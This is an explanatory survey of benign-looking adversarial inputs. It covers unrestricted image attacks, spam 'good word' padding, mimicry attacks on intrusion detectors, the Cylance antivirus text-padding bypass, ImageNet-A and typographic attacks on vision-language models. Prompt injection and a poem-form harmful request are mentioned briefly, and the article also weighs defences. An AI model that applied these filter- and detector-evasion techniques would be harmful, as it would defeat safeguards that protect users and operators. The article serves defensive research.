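# Adversarial inputs that look ordinary: how they mislead AI systems, why filters miss them, and which defences help

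## What a benign-looking adversarial input is

An adversarial input is an input chosen to make an AI system fail. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed set of categories, and the standard example is a picture with a little carefully computed noise added. A benign-looking adversarial input is one that a person or an automated filter would take for ordinary material, such as an unretouched photograph or a routine email.

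Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, show two stop-sign images that look the same to a person. One is an ordinary photograph. The other has a precise pattern of pixel changes added to it, and a neural network classified it as a yield sign. A network can also misread an unaltered stop sign that differs from the signs it learned from. Stop signs in Iran, Turkey, Russia and several other countries carry local wording, as Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2024) point out in *TSCLIP*, and classifiers trained on one region's signs do markedly worse on another's. Tesla's Autopilot had trouble with stop signs partly hidden by leaves, according to the article *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign*. Signs like these contain no added noise for a defence to remove. *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) still lists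 unfamiliar regions and rare signs among the field's open problems.

The stop sign is more useful as an illustration than as an example of a realistic threat. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out that an attacker who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, without knowing anything about machine learning. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports tests of published attacks on commercial sign-recognition systems. Some attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular product, but overall success was much lower than academic results had suggested, possibly because commercial systems memorise where signs are.

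### Two formal definitions

Song, Kushman and colleagues formally defined both kinds of input in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018). Let f(x) be the label that the classifier f gives to an image x, and let o(x) be the label that people would give. Computer scientists call o an oracle, meaning a source of correct answers. The oracle covers only a set O of legitimate images, which are those that look realistic to people, whereas f labels any image, even static. Let T be a set of test images from O whose labels are already known.

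A perturbation-based adversarial example lies a short distance from a test image x′ that the classifier gets right. The set of all such examples is

P = { x in O : for some x′ in T, ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) = o(x′) = o(x) ≠ f(x) }

The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the distance between two images, and ε is the small number that caps that distance. The l∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, the l0 norm is the number of pixels that differ, and the l2 norm is the straight-line distance across all pixels. The chain at the end of the formula requires that the classifier labels the original image correctly, that people would give the new image the same label, and that the classifier gives the new image a different one.

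An unrestricted adversarial example has to satisfy much less:

U = { x in O : o(x) ≠ f(x) }

U is the set of legitimate images that the classifier gets wrong, however they came about. Every member of P is also a member of U, because membership of P requires that x lies in O and that f(x) differs from o(x). U can also contain images outside P, such as a misread Turkish stop sign that lies nowhere near any image in T. The definition of U does not mention an attacker, and a mistake becomes an attack when somebody looks for it and uses it.

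The cap on distance, ε, also supplied the correct labels. If x differs from x′ by an imperceptible amount, the label on x′ almost certainly fits x as well, which Gilmer and colleagues call label propagation. A computer can therefore test a classifier on any number of altered images without asking anyone what they show. Without ε, the true label is uncertain. A newly generated picture meant to show a 3 may look like an 8, in which case a classifier that answers "8" is correct. People therefore have to label the pictures, and Song and colleagues had five crowd workers vote on each of theirs.

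*Natural Adversarial Objects* (Lau, Kim and colleagues, 2021) shows how much this checking matters. The team ran an object detector on about 1.9 million labelled photographs and found 43,860 images with at least one confident apparent error. Five annotators then looked at each candidate. The team dropped images with wrong labels and those in which the object was blurred, hidden or otherwise not obvious, which removed roughly four out of five candidates and left 7,934.

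A small ε also gave some rough assurance that nobody would notice the change. Gilmer and colleagues note that people don't notice when a picture shifts sideways by one pixel, yet for most images this counts as a large change under any of these norms. Without ε, even that rough assurance is gone. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) showed 346 people images from six unrestricted attacks, three that changed colours and three that used diffusion models, a type of image generator. None of the six produced images that passed as unmodified. U therefore contains many inputs that do not look benign.

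Researchers disagree about how much of U should be called "adversarial". *MagNet* (2017), a defence paper, excludes naturally occurring mistakes because they are ordinary test errors and because finding them by brute force would require collecting and labelling huge numbers of images. Fazlija and colleagues define the unrestricted kind as an altered version of an image that the model had classified correctly, which excludes both unaltered photographs and images made from scratch. Others use broader definitions. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) proposed a contest in which attackers could submit any unambiguous input, including one found by guessing and checking. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) allows even unrealistic images, provided people can recognise what they show. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer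 Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) points out that the definition never required imperceptibility, which would make it impossible to create an adversarial example for humans.

The wider reading is better for security, because an attacker has no reason to care whether a mistake counts as a test error. The objection about labour has also weakened, since the detector that Lau and colleagues used picked candidates from photographs that were already labelled and left only about 2 per cent of the collection for people to check.

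### What the attacker is free to do

A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Gilmer and colleagues complained that papers on defences against small perturbations rarely gave a realistic one. They sorted attackers by whether the attacker chooses the starting input and by what the attacker's changes must preserve.

With a *content-preserving perturbation*, the attacker starts from a given item and may change it as visibly as they like, as long as the content survives. For example, someone pirating a pay-per-view boxing match has to get the stream past a system that compares it with copyrighted footage. They can crop the picture or re-film a television screen, because viewers watching for free will put up with the changes.

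An attacker who needs a *non-suspicious input* can make anything from scratch, as long as it would seem real to a person. A voicemail or television advertisement might sound innocent to the people in the room and still cause a voice assistant to unlock a security system or buy something. Gilmer and colleagues concede that this case also assumes that the assistant doesn't confirm the command aloud and that someone whose suspicion matters is listening.

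A *content-constrained input* must carry a payload, but the attacker can choose everything else. A spammer can use any words and pictures that still deliver the advertisement, and a malware writer can rewrite a program freely as long as it still does its damage. The last option, the *unconstrained input*, doesn't need a payload. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition can hold anything in front of the camera.

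The taxonomy's fifth entry is a change so small that no person could tell the result from the original. This is the closest match to the set P, and the only entry for which Gilmer and colleagues found no compelling real case. Subtlety may help attackers by delaying discovery, but an attacker who fails with an invisible change can usually try a visible one. In the spam and phone cases, the attacker needs to deceive only the machine, so "looks benign" needs a more careful definition.

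### Three senses of "looks benign"

An input can look benign *to a person*. The plainest case is an ordinary photograph that a classifier gets wrong. Another is a routine email, web page or street sign in which an attacker has placed text that an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, treats as an instruction. This technique is called prompt injection.

An input can look benign to a filter without fooling a human reader. Someone who receives a spam message padded with harmless words sees at once that it is an advertisement. Similarly, a person who reads a harmful request written as a poem will generally understand the request, but a filter trained on plainly worded requests may not flag it.

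In other cases *each part really is harmless*. Someone can divide a harmful project into questions that would be fine to answer for anybody. A player can beat a superhuman Go program using only legal moves, and a true but irrelevant sentence can throw off a model's arithmetic. Data poisoning, in which an attacker places examples in a model's training data to change how the model later behaves, can belong here or under the first sense, depending on whether each example is harmless or only looks harmless.

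This distinction determines what kind of check could work. A human reviewer would stop the padded spam, but would have to read everyone's mail. The same reviewer would see nothing suspicious in a photograph that a classifier has misread, but would name the object correctly, so the check works only if the reviewer is asked to identify the object rather than look for tampering. When each part of an attack is harmless, nobody can detect the attack by inspecting the parts one at a time. Song and colleagues' definition can be extended to this case if the oracle o stands for the right decision instead of the right label, and x stands for the whole series of requests, since f and o agree on any single request.

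### Defences and how researchers test them

A *filter* checks what goes into a model, or what comes out, and blocks what it classifies as harmful. It can miss an attack or block something harmless. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless inputs that it wrongly flags. Suppose a service receives a million harmless messages a day and 100 attacks. A filter that catches every attack at a false positive rate of 1 per cent will also block 10,000 harmless messages. Designers therefore accept some missed attacks in order to block fewer harmless messages. Losing an important email to the spam folder is worse than seeing one advertisement, and Gilmer and colleagues note that spam classifiers take this into account.

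An *anomaly detector* flags inputs that are unlike those seen in normal use, and needs no information about what attacks look like. A traffic-sign recogniser in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) does something similar with an "unknown" label for signs outside its 41 categories. It correctly labelled a large blue direction board in an unfamiliar format as unknown, with 91 per cent confidence, but labelled a decorative blue roadside board with writing on it as a direction sign, with 89 per cent confidence. The decorative board had the same blue rectangle, white text and proportions as the direction signs in the training data. These are *shortcut features*, which predict the right answer in training but are not what makes a board a direction sign. An anomaly detector can therefore treat an input with these features as entirely normal even when it does not belong to the class they predict.

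Researchers usually report the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that produce the result the attacker wanted, as judged by a stated rule. The figure means little unless we know whether the attacker could respond to the defence. An *adaptive attack* is one designed against the particular defence in place. When the attacker must choose a method first, the defender can train on samples of what it produces. An attacker who chooses after the defence is in place can study it and work around it. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 published defences that later work showed to be weaker than reported, so a low success rate for attacks that ignore the defence is best read as an optimistic estimate of how well the defence works.

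*Adversarial training* teaches a model to handle attacks by training it on them. In the usual version for images, the computer searches within distance ε of each training picture for the change that most increases the model's error, then trains the model on the altered picture with the original label. The limit ε restricts the search and keeps the label correct, but the model tends not to be protected against larger changes. Song and colleagues generated new images that fooled models trained this way. When Gilmer and colleagues altered only the background pixels of handwritten digits, without limiting the size of the change, the leading defence of the time failed completely. They also found that many defences against small perturbations made models less accurate on ordinary test images, which gives an attacker more unaltered images that the model already gets wrong.

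## Spam and malware padded with harmless content

The oldest way to make a harmful input look ordinary is to leave the harmful part unchanged and add harmless material around it. Spammers were padding emails this way by the early 2000s. Padding can work against any filter that lets harmless content cancel out suspicious content, and antivirus software later turned out to have the same weakness.

### How harmless words outweigh suspicious ones

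A statistical spam filter learns how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate mail. The naive Bayes filter, the most popular kind in 2005, gives each message the score

log [ P(spam) / P(legit) ] + Σ log [ P(word | spam) / P(word | legit) ]

The first term compares the share of incoming mail that is spam with the share that is legitimate. The sum adds one term for each word. P(word | spam) is the probability that a spam message contains the word, and P(word | legit) is the same probability for legitimate mail. A word that is more common in spam raises the score, and a word that is more common in legitimate mail lowers it. The filter blocks any message whose score exceeds a threshold. It is "naive" because it treats words as independent, so a word counts the same whatever surrounds it.

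Suppose an advertisement scores +6, the threshold is 0, and the spammer knows some words that each contribute −0.3. If the scores use natural logarithms, each of these words is only about 1.35 times as common in legitimate mail as in spam. Adding twenty of them brings the score to 0, and a twenty-first lowers it to −0.3, so the filter delivers the advertisement with its sales pitch unchanged.

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how many words a spammer would need to add to get a message past a filter. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail volunteers had labelled. Both add up word weights, but the maximum entropy filter chooses its weights to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. They tested the filters on 10,000 later messages to other users, with the false positive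 rate fixed at 10 per cent. That rate is high, but some of it came from the volunteers' labelling mistakes, and the filters were easier to fool at 5 per cent.

Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, since so many spammers were already using them. Common English words helped, but it took between 845 and 2,110 of them to get a typical blocked message through. Words that were common in ordinary English and rare in spam worked far better. Spammers who could send test messages and see which ones got through needed fewer words still:

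| Attacker's method | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Best word list, no test messages | 112 words | 149 words |
| Quick search | 59 words (3,083 test messages) | 20 words (4,262) |
| Thorough search | 29 words (61,982) | 9 words (68,987) |

Each entry is the number of added words that gets half of the blocked spam delivered. Without attacks, the maximum entropy filter missed 31 per cent less spam than naive Bayes, but adding nine words was enough to get half of its blocked spam through. It put much larger negative weights on some words, so each of those words could offset more signs of spam. Training it to use smaller weights forced attackers to add 60 to 100 per cent more words, but it was still easier to fool than naive Bayes.

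Frequent retraining was the only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective. The attacks made the filters block 63 to more than 99 per cent less spam, depending on the filter and the word list. After retraining on data that included padded spam, both filters blocked about as much as they had before the attacks. This works only if the operator can retrain faster than spammers can find new words. Lowd and Meek said they assumed and hoped that operators could. Learning from padded messages can also make a filter misclassify more legitimate messages as spam, as happened in an experiment reviewed in Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006).

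### Attacks made of normal behaviour

Attackers can also get around anomaly detectors, which have no list of suspicious features to outweigh. Wagner and Soto (2002) showed this in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*. They studied pH, which monitors system calls, the requests a running program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file. During training, pH records every sequence of six consecutive calls. It then counts sequences missing from its records and slows the program down as they accumulate.

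Wagner and Soto trained pH on a file-transfer server for two days and confirmed that it detected an existing attack on that server. They then used a computer search to find a version of the attack that would do similar harm using only sequences pH had recorded. This version produced no mismatches, so no alarm threshold would have caught it. Almost any system call can serve as padding, because a program can make the call and ignore the result. More generally, a detector that flags only unfamiliar sequences cannot catch an attack made entirely of normal ones.

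The experiment covered one attack, one server program and one detector, and Wagner and Soto never ran the modified attack against a protected machine. They also had to redesign the attack, because the server never made three of the original calls in normal operation. A narrower record of normal behaviour gives an attacker less to work with, so Wagner and Soto advised designers to keep it as small and precise as possible. They also suggested checking the details of each call, since pH could not distinguish opening an ordinary file from opening the password file.

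### The video game and the antivirus model

Malware still works after someone pads its file with data that the program never uses. In *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019), the security firm Skylight Cyber reported that adding text from a video game, which it later named as Rocket League, made Cylance's antivirus model classify malware as harmless. The model reduced each file to about 7,000 features, many of which depended on pieces of text in the file, and scored it from −1,000 (most malicious) to +1,000 (most harmless). Cylance had also added a list of exceptions for a few dozen families of programs, including the game, and the researchers guessed that the main model might favour the game's text as well.

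Adding the text raised the score of Mimikatz, a well-known hacking tool, from −852 to +999. The method also worked on all ten programs in a list of the top malware for May 2019. When the researchers added the text several times to each of 384 malicious files, 88.54 per cent passed as harmless. The text was a shortcut feature, a good sign of a harmless file only as long as nobody put it in malware.

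BlackBerry Cylance (2019) confirmed the flaw but said that it "was not a universal bypass as reported" and that the technique got past one anti-malware component in certain circumstances. The CERT Coordination Center's public warning, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), reports a 50 per cent success rate in Cylance's own tests and notes that an attacker would need little effort regardless. "Universal" was too strong, since Cylance still caught some files in Skylight Cyber's test. But the researchers had also run modified malware on machines protected by Cylance, and no other component stopped it.

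Cylance removed the features that were easiest to manipulate, added checks for tampering, and changed the model to detect when certain features carried too much weight. The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop this particular text, but thought attackers could almost certainly still fool the model by manipulating the remaining features. It recommended keeping older methods, such as signatures of known malware, alongside machine learning. In September 2019 Skylight Cyber reported that the method still worked on the home edition. Cylance said it had fixed the business edition, but Skylight could not check this.

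### Scores that harmless features cannot lower

Cylance's patch dealt with particular features. A more general defence is to build the detector so that harmless features can never lower the suspicion score. A classifier f, where a higher score means more suspicious, is monotonic if f(x) ≤ f(x′) whenever no feature has a lower value in x′ than in x. If padding can only raise feature values, it can't make a file look safer to a monotonic classifier.

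In a spam filter, this means having no negative word weights. The 21 harmless words in the earlier example would then have no effect on the score. But legitimate mail would also lose the benefit of its harmless words. Suppose the advertisement's +6 comes entirely from suspicious words, while a legitimate newsletter gets +7 from suspicious words and −9 from harmless ones. The ordinary filter scores the newsletter at −2 and delivers it. Without negative weights, the newsletter scores 7 and the advertisement 6, so any threshold that blocks the advertisement also blocks the newsletter. The designer has to accept more false positives or let more spam through, unless the filter can find other suspicious features that separate the two.

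In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) measured how much detection is lost with this defence, using more than a million programs from VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products. They kept only features that an attacker could not easily change in the direction that helps evade detection. For example, malware can easily import extra library functions, but removing one that it uses may break it. At a false positive rate of about 1 per cent, the monotonic classifier detected 61.9 per cent of malware, against 74.6 per cent for an ordinary classifier that used all the features. The monotonic classifier would have had to flag more harmless programs to catch as much malware as the ordinary one.

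Letting either classifier flag a file recovers most of the loss. One combination detected 73 per cent of malware at a false positive rate of about 1 per cent. The monotonic classifier accounted for 56 per cent of the malware, which attackers could not hide with the easy changes in the threat model. They might still be able to disguise the other 17 per cent. Microsoft adopted this arrangement in its Defender antivirus in late 2018, running monotonic models alongside ordinary ones. The monotonic models detected less malware overall, but one of them blocked malware that nothing else caught on an average of 200,000 devices a month.

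The guarantee depends on correct assumptions about what attackers can change. Incer and colleagues counted a digital signature from a short list of trusted companies as a sign of safety, reasoning that malware writers could not obtain one. Microsoft's models ignore signatures, because criminals had impersonated real businesses to get trusted certificates. The evidence on networks that read a file's raw bytes is also conflicting. In *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018), Fleshman, Raff and colleagues removed the negative weights from one such network, MalConv, and reported that almost no padded malware got past it. *Mal2GCN* (2021) cites later studies in which added content fooled the non-negative version.

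Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, show how much a detector's robustness depends on the features it uses. They ran eight automated attacks on 200 malware samples that each detector had caught, and measured the share that none of the attacks could disguise. With EMBER, a standard set of several thousand file measurements, that share was 75 per cent for an ordinary classifier built from decision trees and 73.5 per cent for its monotonic counterpart. Monotonicity did not help because padding can lower some of these measurements. For example, one group records each character's share of a file's readable text, which shrinks when other text is added.

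The team then chose 40 features that are hard to lower, such as the number of sections in the file. With these features, the monotonic classifier resisted padding on every sample, but the ordinary one also did so on 99 per cent. The monotonic version was also much worse at telling malware from harmless programs. It had a 76.2 per cent chance of ranking a random malicious file above a random harmless one, against 92.3 per cent for the ordinary version. Most of the protection in this test therefore came from the choice of features. Monotonicity adds a guarantee against padding methods beyond the eight that the team tried, as long as those methods cannot lower any of the 40 features.

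In the same study, adversarial training stopped about 95 per cent of attacks without making detection less accurate, although it comes with no such guarantee.

### Malware that antivirus products miss today

*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) provides the best recent measure of how often evasion succeeds. It covers 3.2 million files that first appeared on VirusTotal between September 2023 and December 2024. A separate "challenge set" contains 6,315 malicious files that none of about 70 antivirus products detected at first. At least five products flagged each file when VirusTotal scanned it again a month or more later.

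A standard classifier trained on the main collection detected 94.48 per cent of the malware in an ordinary test set at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. Joyce and colleagues also scored it on a measure that combines the share of malware found with the share of alarms that are correct, where 1 is perfect. Its score fell from 0.997 on the ordinary test set to 0.572 on the challenge set.

Part of that fall comes from the proportion of malware in each test. Half the files in the ordinary test were malicious, whereas the challenge test mixed its 6,315 files with 303,000 harmless ones, and false alarms count for more when malware is rare. But the team also tested 2,709 files from new malware families against the same harmless files. Malware was even rarer in that test, yet the result was 0.899, so the challenge files are harder to detect. Joyce and colleagues selected the challenge files because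 they had escaped detection, regardless of how, so the number that used padding is unknown. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) describes a more controlled approach, in which researchers alter malware themselves to test detectors.

Another option is to judge a program by what its code does. Microsoft's Project Ire is an AI system that uses reverse-engineering tools to examine a program's code and gather evidence about whether it is dangerous. Padding that the program never uses should affect this kind of analysis much less. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft unveils Project Ire, an AI system that automatically detects malware*, the system identified 90 per cent of the malware in a test on Windows drivers, with very few false positives. In a trial on files that were especially hard to classify, 89 per cent of the files it flagged were malicious, but this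 figure doesn't show how many malicious files it missed.

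## Ordinary-looking images that classifiers get wrong

Someone attacking an image classifier has more freedom than a spammer or a malware writer, because the picture only has to show a recognisable bird or digit. The attacker can generate new pictures until the classifier gets one wrong, or look for existing photographs that it misclassifies.

### Generating a digit that the classifier misreads

Song and colleagues generated their images with a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, a generator turns random numbers into images, and a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell those images from real ones. The two networks improve by competing with each other. Their GAN also lets the user choose what the image shows. Its generator g(z, y) takes a label y, such as 3, and a list of m random numbers z, called the latent code. Changing z but not y produces a different image of a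 3. An extra network c, the auxiliary classifier, learns to identify the digit in each image.

The attack searches for a latent code that produces a misleading image. Suppose the attacker wants a 3 that the target classifier f reads as an 8. They choose a random starting code z⁰ and then adjust z to make the sum L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂ as small as possible. The λs are weights that the attacker chooses, and the three terms are

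L₀ = −log f(8 | g(z, 3))

L₁ = (1/m) Σ max( |zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0 )

L₂ = −log c(3 | g(z, 3))

L₀ gets smaller as the target becomes more confident that the image is an 8. L₂ gets smaller as the auxiliary classifier becomes more confident that it is a 3, which makes the search less likely to just draw an 8. This helps only if the two classifiers tend to make different mistakes, as Song and colleagues assumed they would. L₁ keeps the search near a random starting point, since otherwise it might find the same image every time. L₁ is zero while every number in the latent code stays within ε of its starting value. This limit applies only to the code, so the pixels can change by any amount.

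Song and colleagues give a simplified argument for why such codes should exist. Suppose the target's score for "8" is roughly a weighted sum of the numbers in z, with weights w₁ to wₘ. Moving each number by ε in the direction that raises the score adds ε(|w₁| + … + |wₘ|) to it. If the code has enough numbers, these small changes can raise the score enough to change the target's answer. The usual explanation for perturbation attacks applies the same reasoning to pixels.

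Five crowd workers then voted on what each image showed, with "N/A" as an option. Their majority vote was correct for 99.6 per cent of real handwritten digits.

### Why the certificates still hold

Song and colleagues tested the attack on two digit classifiers with certified defences. A certificate is a mathematical proof that the classifier will label a particular image correctly as long as no pixel changes by more than ε. Here ε was 0.1, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. The proofs implied that changes within this limit could make one classifier mislabel at most 35.0 per cent of images and the other at most 5.8 per cent.

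The team generated 1,000 images of each digit against each classifier. By design, each classifier misread every image made against it, so the labellers only had to decide whether each image showed the intended digit. They agreed that it did for 86.6 per cent of the images made against the first classifier and 88.8 per cent of those made against the second. For images of the digit 1, the figures were only 48.3 and 57.3 per cent.

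These figures measure how many of the attacker's images were valid, not how often the classifiers would misread ordinary handwriting. They also can't be compared directly with the certified limits, which are shares of real images.

The certificates remain correct because they cover only images close to a certified one. If a generated 3 has a stroke one pixel to the left of where it is in the nearest real 3, some pixels can differ by almost the full range. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* reports that, among ten digits made with a related attack, the smallest l∞ distance to any training image was 0.838, more than eight times the certified distance.

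An attacker could also fool these classifiers with larger perturbations, but people would notice the changes more easily. When Song and colleagues raised ε to 0.31 for one classifier and 0.2 for the other, a standard perturbation attack succeeded 86.0 and 83.5 per cent of the time. Shown an altered digit beside a real one, people picked out the altered one in 92.9 and 87.6 per cent of cases. They picked out the generated digits less often, in 76.8 and 78.2 per cent of cases, but still more often than the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

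Adversarial training did not stop the attack either. Against a well-known adversarially trained digit classifier, 85.2 per cent of the generated images were valid and misclassified as the digit the attacker wanted, while the best published perturbation attack succeeded 10.4 per cent of the time. When the task was to classify faces as male or female, the figures were 91.1 and 20.5 per cent.

The attacker needed full access to the target, though, and most of the images fooled only that target. When Song and colleagues gave the valid digits to a network with the same design but no adversarial training, it classified 95.1 per cent correctly. Adding a little optimised noise to the images lowered its accuracy to 78.3 per cent.

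### Retraining and newer generators

Defenders could train the classifier on the generated images. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* tested this defence against its own attack, which retrains the generator to produce images that fool a particular classifier. Each round added 80,000 generated images to the training data, trained the classifier until it got almost all of them right, and then retrained the generator against the improved classifier. The generator's success rate rose above 80 per cent in the early rounds, and the pattern was the same 30 rounds later. A generator that can draw digits in many ways can apparently keep finding kinds that the classifier has not yet learned.

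Newer attacks start from a written description. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction*, used a diffusion model, which creates an image by starting with random noise and removing it over many steps. An attacker could adjust the image at each step, but early adjustments may not work later because a classifier's output on a half-finished image poorly predicts its output on the final one. Their method therefore estimates the finished image in one to four coarse steps, tests that estimate on a classifier, and uses the result to adjust the current image. It also limits how far the image can drift from what the model would otherwise have produced, which helps the image keep matching the description.

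The description can also apply to only part of the picture, leaving the attacker free to use the background. Hu and colleagues extended the method to three-dimensional objects by testing each object from many camera positions. They report that their pictures fool unfamiliar models more often than those from earlier methods, so an attacker would not need full access to the target. The pictures may not look ordinary to people, though. Fazlija and colleagues tested three diffusion-based attacks, and the resulting images did not pass as unmodified.

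### The bird-or-bicycle contest

A classifier that faces unlimited kinds of images might do better if it could decline to answer. Brown and colleagues, most of them at Google Brain, based their proposed contest on this idea. Defenders would submit a model that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". An attacker would win by finding a single image that every human judge considered clearly a bird or clearly a bicycle, but that the model confidently labelled as the other.

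A model that always abstained would never make a mistake, so Brown and colleagues added a coverage rule. They word it in several ways, but the strictest version requires a model to answer at least 80 per cent of a private set of ordinary images and get every answer right. The model can abstain on anything else, including every image an attacker submits. This rule suits a system that can ask a person for help, though it lets the model abstain on up to one in five ordinary images.

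The other rules favoured the attackers, who would receive each model's code and trained weights. The organisers would publish the submitted attacks every week, and any new defence would have to withstand all the earlier attacks. The first defence to survive for 90 days after the organisers had offered a prize for breaking it would win half the prize pool. The organisers had not yet decided the size of the pool.

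A warm-up before the contest used three fixed attacks, of which two changed pixels and one shifted and rotated pictures. Each model could leave a fifth of the images unanswered. An ordinary network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, scored 92.2 per cent on the shifted and rotated pictures, but only 1.6 and 4.0 per cent on the two sets with changed pixels. In December 2019 Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a model that scored 100 per cent on all three sets.

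The full contest seems never to have started. On their project page, Brown and colleagues still say they are checking Qin and Uesato's entry and "preparing to launch the full-fledged version of the contest". According to a third-party directory of software projects, Brown and colleagues' code was last changed on 17 September 2020. The perfect warm-up score therefore does not answer the contest's main question. Brown and colleagues had expected many warm-up entries to handle the three known attacks but fail against others.

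### ImageNet-A: unaltered photographs

Attackers do not need a generator if they can find enough photographs that a model already misclassifies. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) assembled 7,500 such photographs into a test set, ImageNet-A. They first chose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes so that confusing any two would be a glaring error, such as mistaking a Persian cat for a candle, rather than a minor one, such as confusing two similar breeds of terrier.

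For each class, the researchers downloaded photographs from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr, where users had already tagged them. They then ran two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on ten crops of each photograph. They discarded the photograph if either version got any crop right or gave the correct class more than 15 per cent confidence. To keep the errors varied, they allowed each confusion, such as Persian cat for lynx, at most 15 times. Finally, they picked clear, good-quality photographs that showed only one of the classes. For dragonflies, they started with 81,413 photographs. Filtering with the classifiers left 8,925, the limit on repeated confusions left 1,452, and the team chose 80.

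Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that people label about 90 per cent of ImageNet-A correctly. A newly trained ResNet-50 got 2.17 per cent right. A low score was expected, since they had used similar networks to filter the images. But DenseNet-121, a different design not used in the selection, also scored only about 2 per cent, compared with above 90 per cent on ordinary photographs of the same classes.

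Most of the remedies tested helped little. The best way of altering or mixing training pictures raised ResNet-50's score to 7.3 per cent, and about ten times as much training data raised it to 11.41 per cent. Even training on four-fifths of ImageNet-A brought no clear improvement on the remaining fifth. Better network designs helped more, and the best scored 28.2 per cent.

Hendrycks and colleagues also tested whether a model could use low confidence to decide when to abstain. Their second dataset, ImageNet-O, contains 2,000 images of things that belong to none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes but that ResNet-50 had confidently assigned to one. They measured how well a classifier's confidence separated these images from ordinary ones, on a scale where guessing scores about 16.7 and perfect separation scores 100. The best network they describe scored only 24.8. A model that abstains only when its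 confidence is low would therefore still classify many of these images.

### Where recent models stand

The best image models now roughly match Hendrycks and colleagues' estimate of human accuracy on ImageNet-A. Most are vision-language models, which learn from pictures paired with captions. OpenAI's CLIP, the best-known early example, converts pictures and text into lists of numbers and learns to give a picture and its caption similar lists. To classify a photograph, it compares the picture with phrases such as "a photo of a dragonfly" and chooses the closest match. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the model was not trained on that particular set of classes.

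*Perception Encoder* (2025) gives zero-shot results for many such models, including the SigLIP family and the paper's own PE models:

| Model | Size of image network (parameters) | Ordinary ImageNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP-B | 0.1 billion | 76.2% | 45.1% |
| SigLIP2-B | 0.1 billion | 78.2% | 55.0% |
| SigLIP-L | 0.3 billion | 82.1% | 76.5% |
| SigLIP2-L | 0.3 billion | 83.1% | 84.3% |
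| PE-L | 0.3 billion | 83.5% | 89.0% |
| SigLIP2-g | 1.1 billion | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| PE-G | 1.9 billion | 85.4% | 92.6% |

From the top row to the bottom, accuracy rises by 9 points on ImageNet and by more than 47 on ImageNet-A. Models with similar ImageNet accuracy can therefore differ greatly on difficult photographs. The best models score higher on ImageNet-A than on ImageNet, probably because ImageNet-A has fewer classes and they are easier to tell apart.

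In *IronViT*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found a similar spread among models available in September 2026. On ImageNet-A, PE-L scored 90.24 per cent, a SigLIP2 model of similar size scored 85.56 per cent, and C-RADIOv4, a model trained to imitate several others, scored 80.92 per cent. Their scores on ordinary ImageNet differed by less than three points.

Natural photographs could still be a threat despite these results. Hendrycks and colleagues chose the images because ResNet-50 misread them, and an attacker today would choose images that the current model misreads. PE-G still gets about 555 of the 7,500 wrong, although some of those may be labelling errors or photographs that people would misread too. The photographs came from public websites, so models trained on billions of web images may have seen some of them.

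### Misleading written labels

Vision-language models can mistake a written word in a picture for the name of the object, a weakness that ImageNet-A barely tests. If someone puts a note reading "taxi" beside a clock, the model may answer "taxi", while a person would see the note and still say that the picture shows a clock. Researchers call this a typographic attack. It differs from attacks that use written signs to give commands to robots.

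Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, photographed this situation 1,162 times, with 660 kinds of object and 206 misleading words or phrases. Nine people wrote the words on sticky notes and took the pictures with their own phones. The team then made a second version of each picture with the writing painted over in the colour of the note. The two versions differ only in the writing, so any difference in accuracy must come from the words. For each picture, the model had to choose between the object and the word:

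| Model | Writing covered | Writing visible |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP (ViT-L-14-336) | 99.22% | 33.85% |
| SigLIP (ViT-B-16) | 99.22% | 81.40% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7 billion parameters | 97.50% | 58.43% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion parameters | 98.97% | 84.85% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.40% | 84.68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.31% | 91.13% |
| GPT-4o | 99.48% | 96.82% |

The CLIP model gave the written word as its answer about two times in three, so its accuracy was below the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two options. Across the 99 CLIP-type models that Westerhoff and colleagues tested, the writing lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points.

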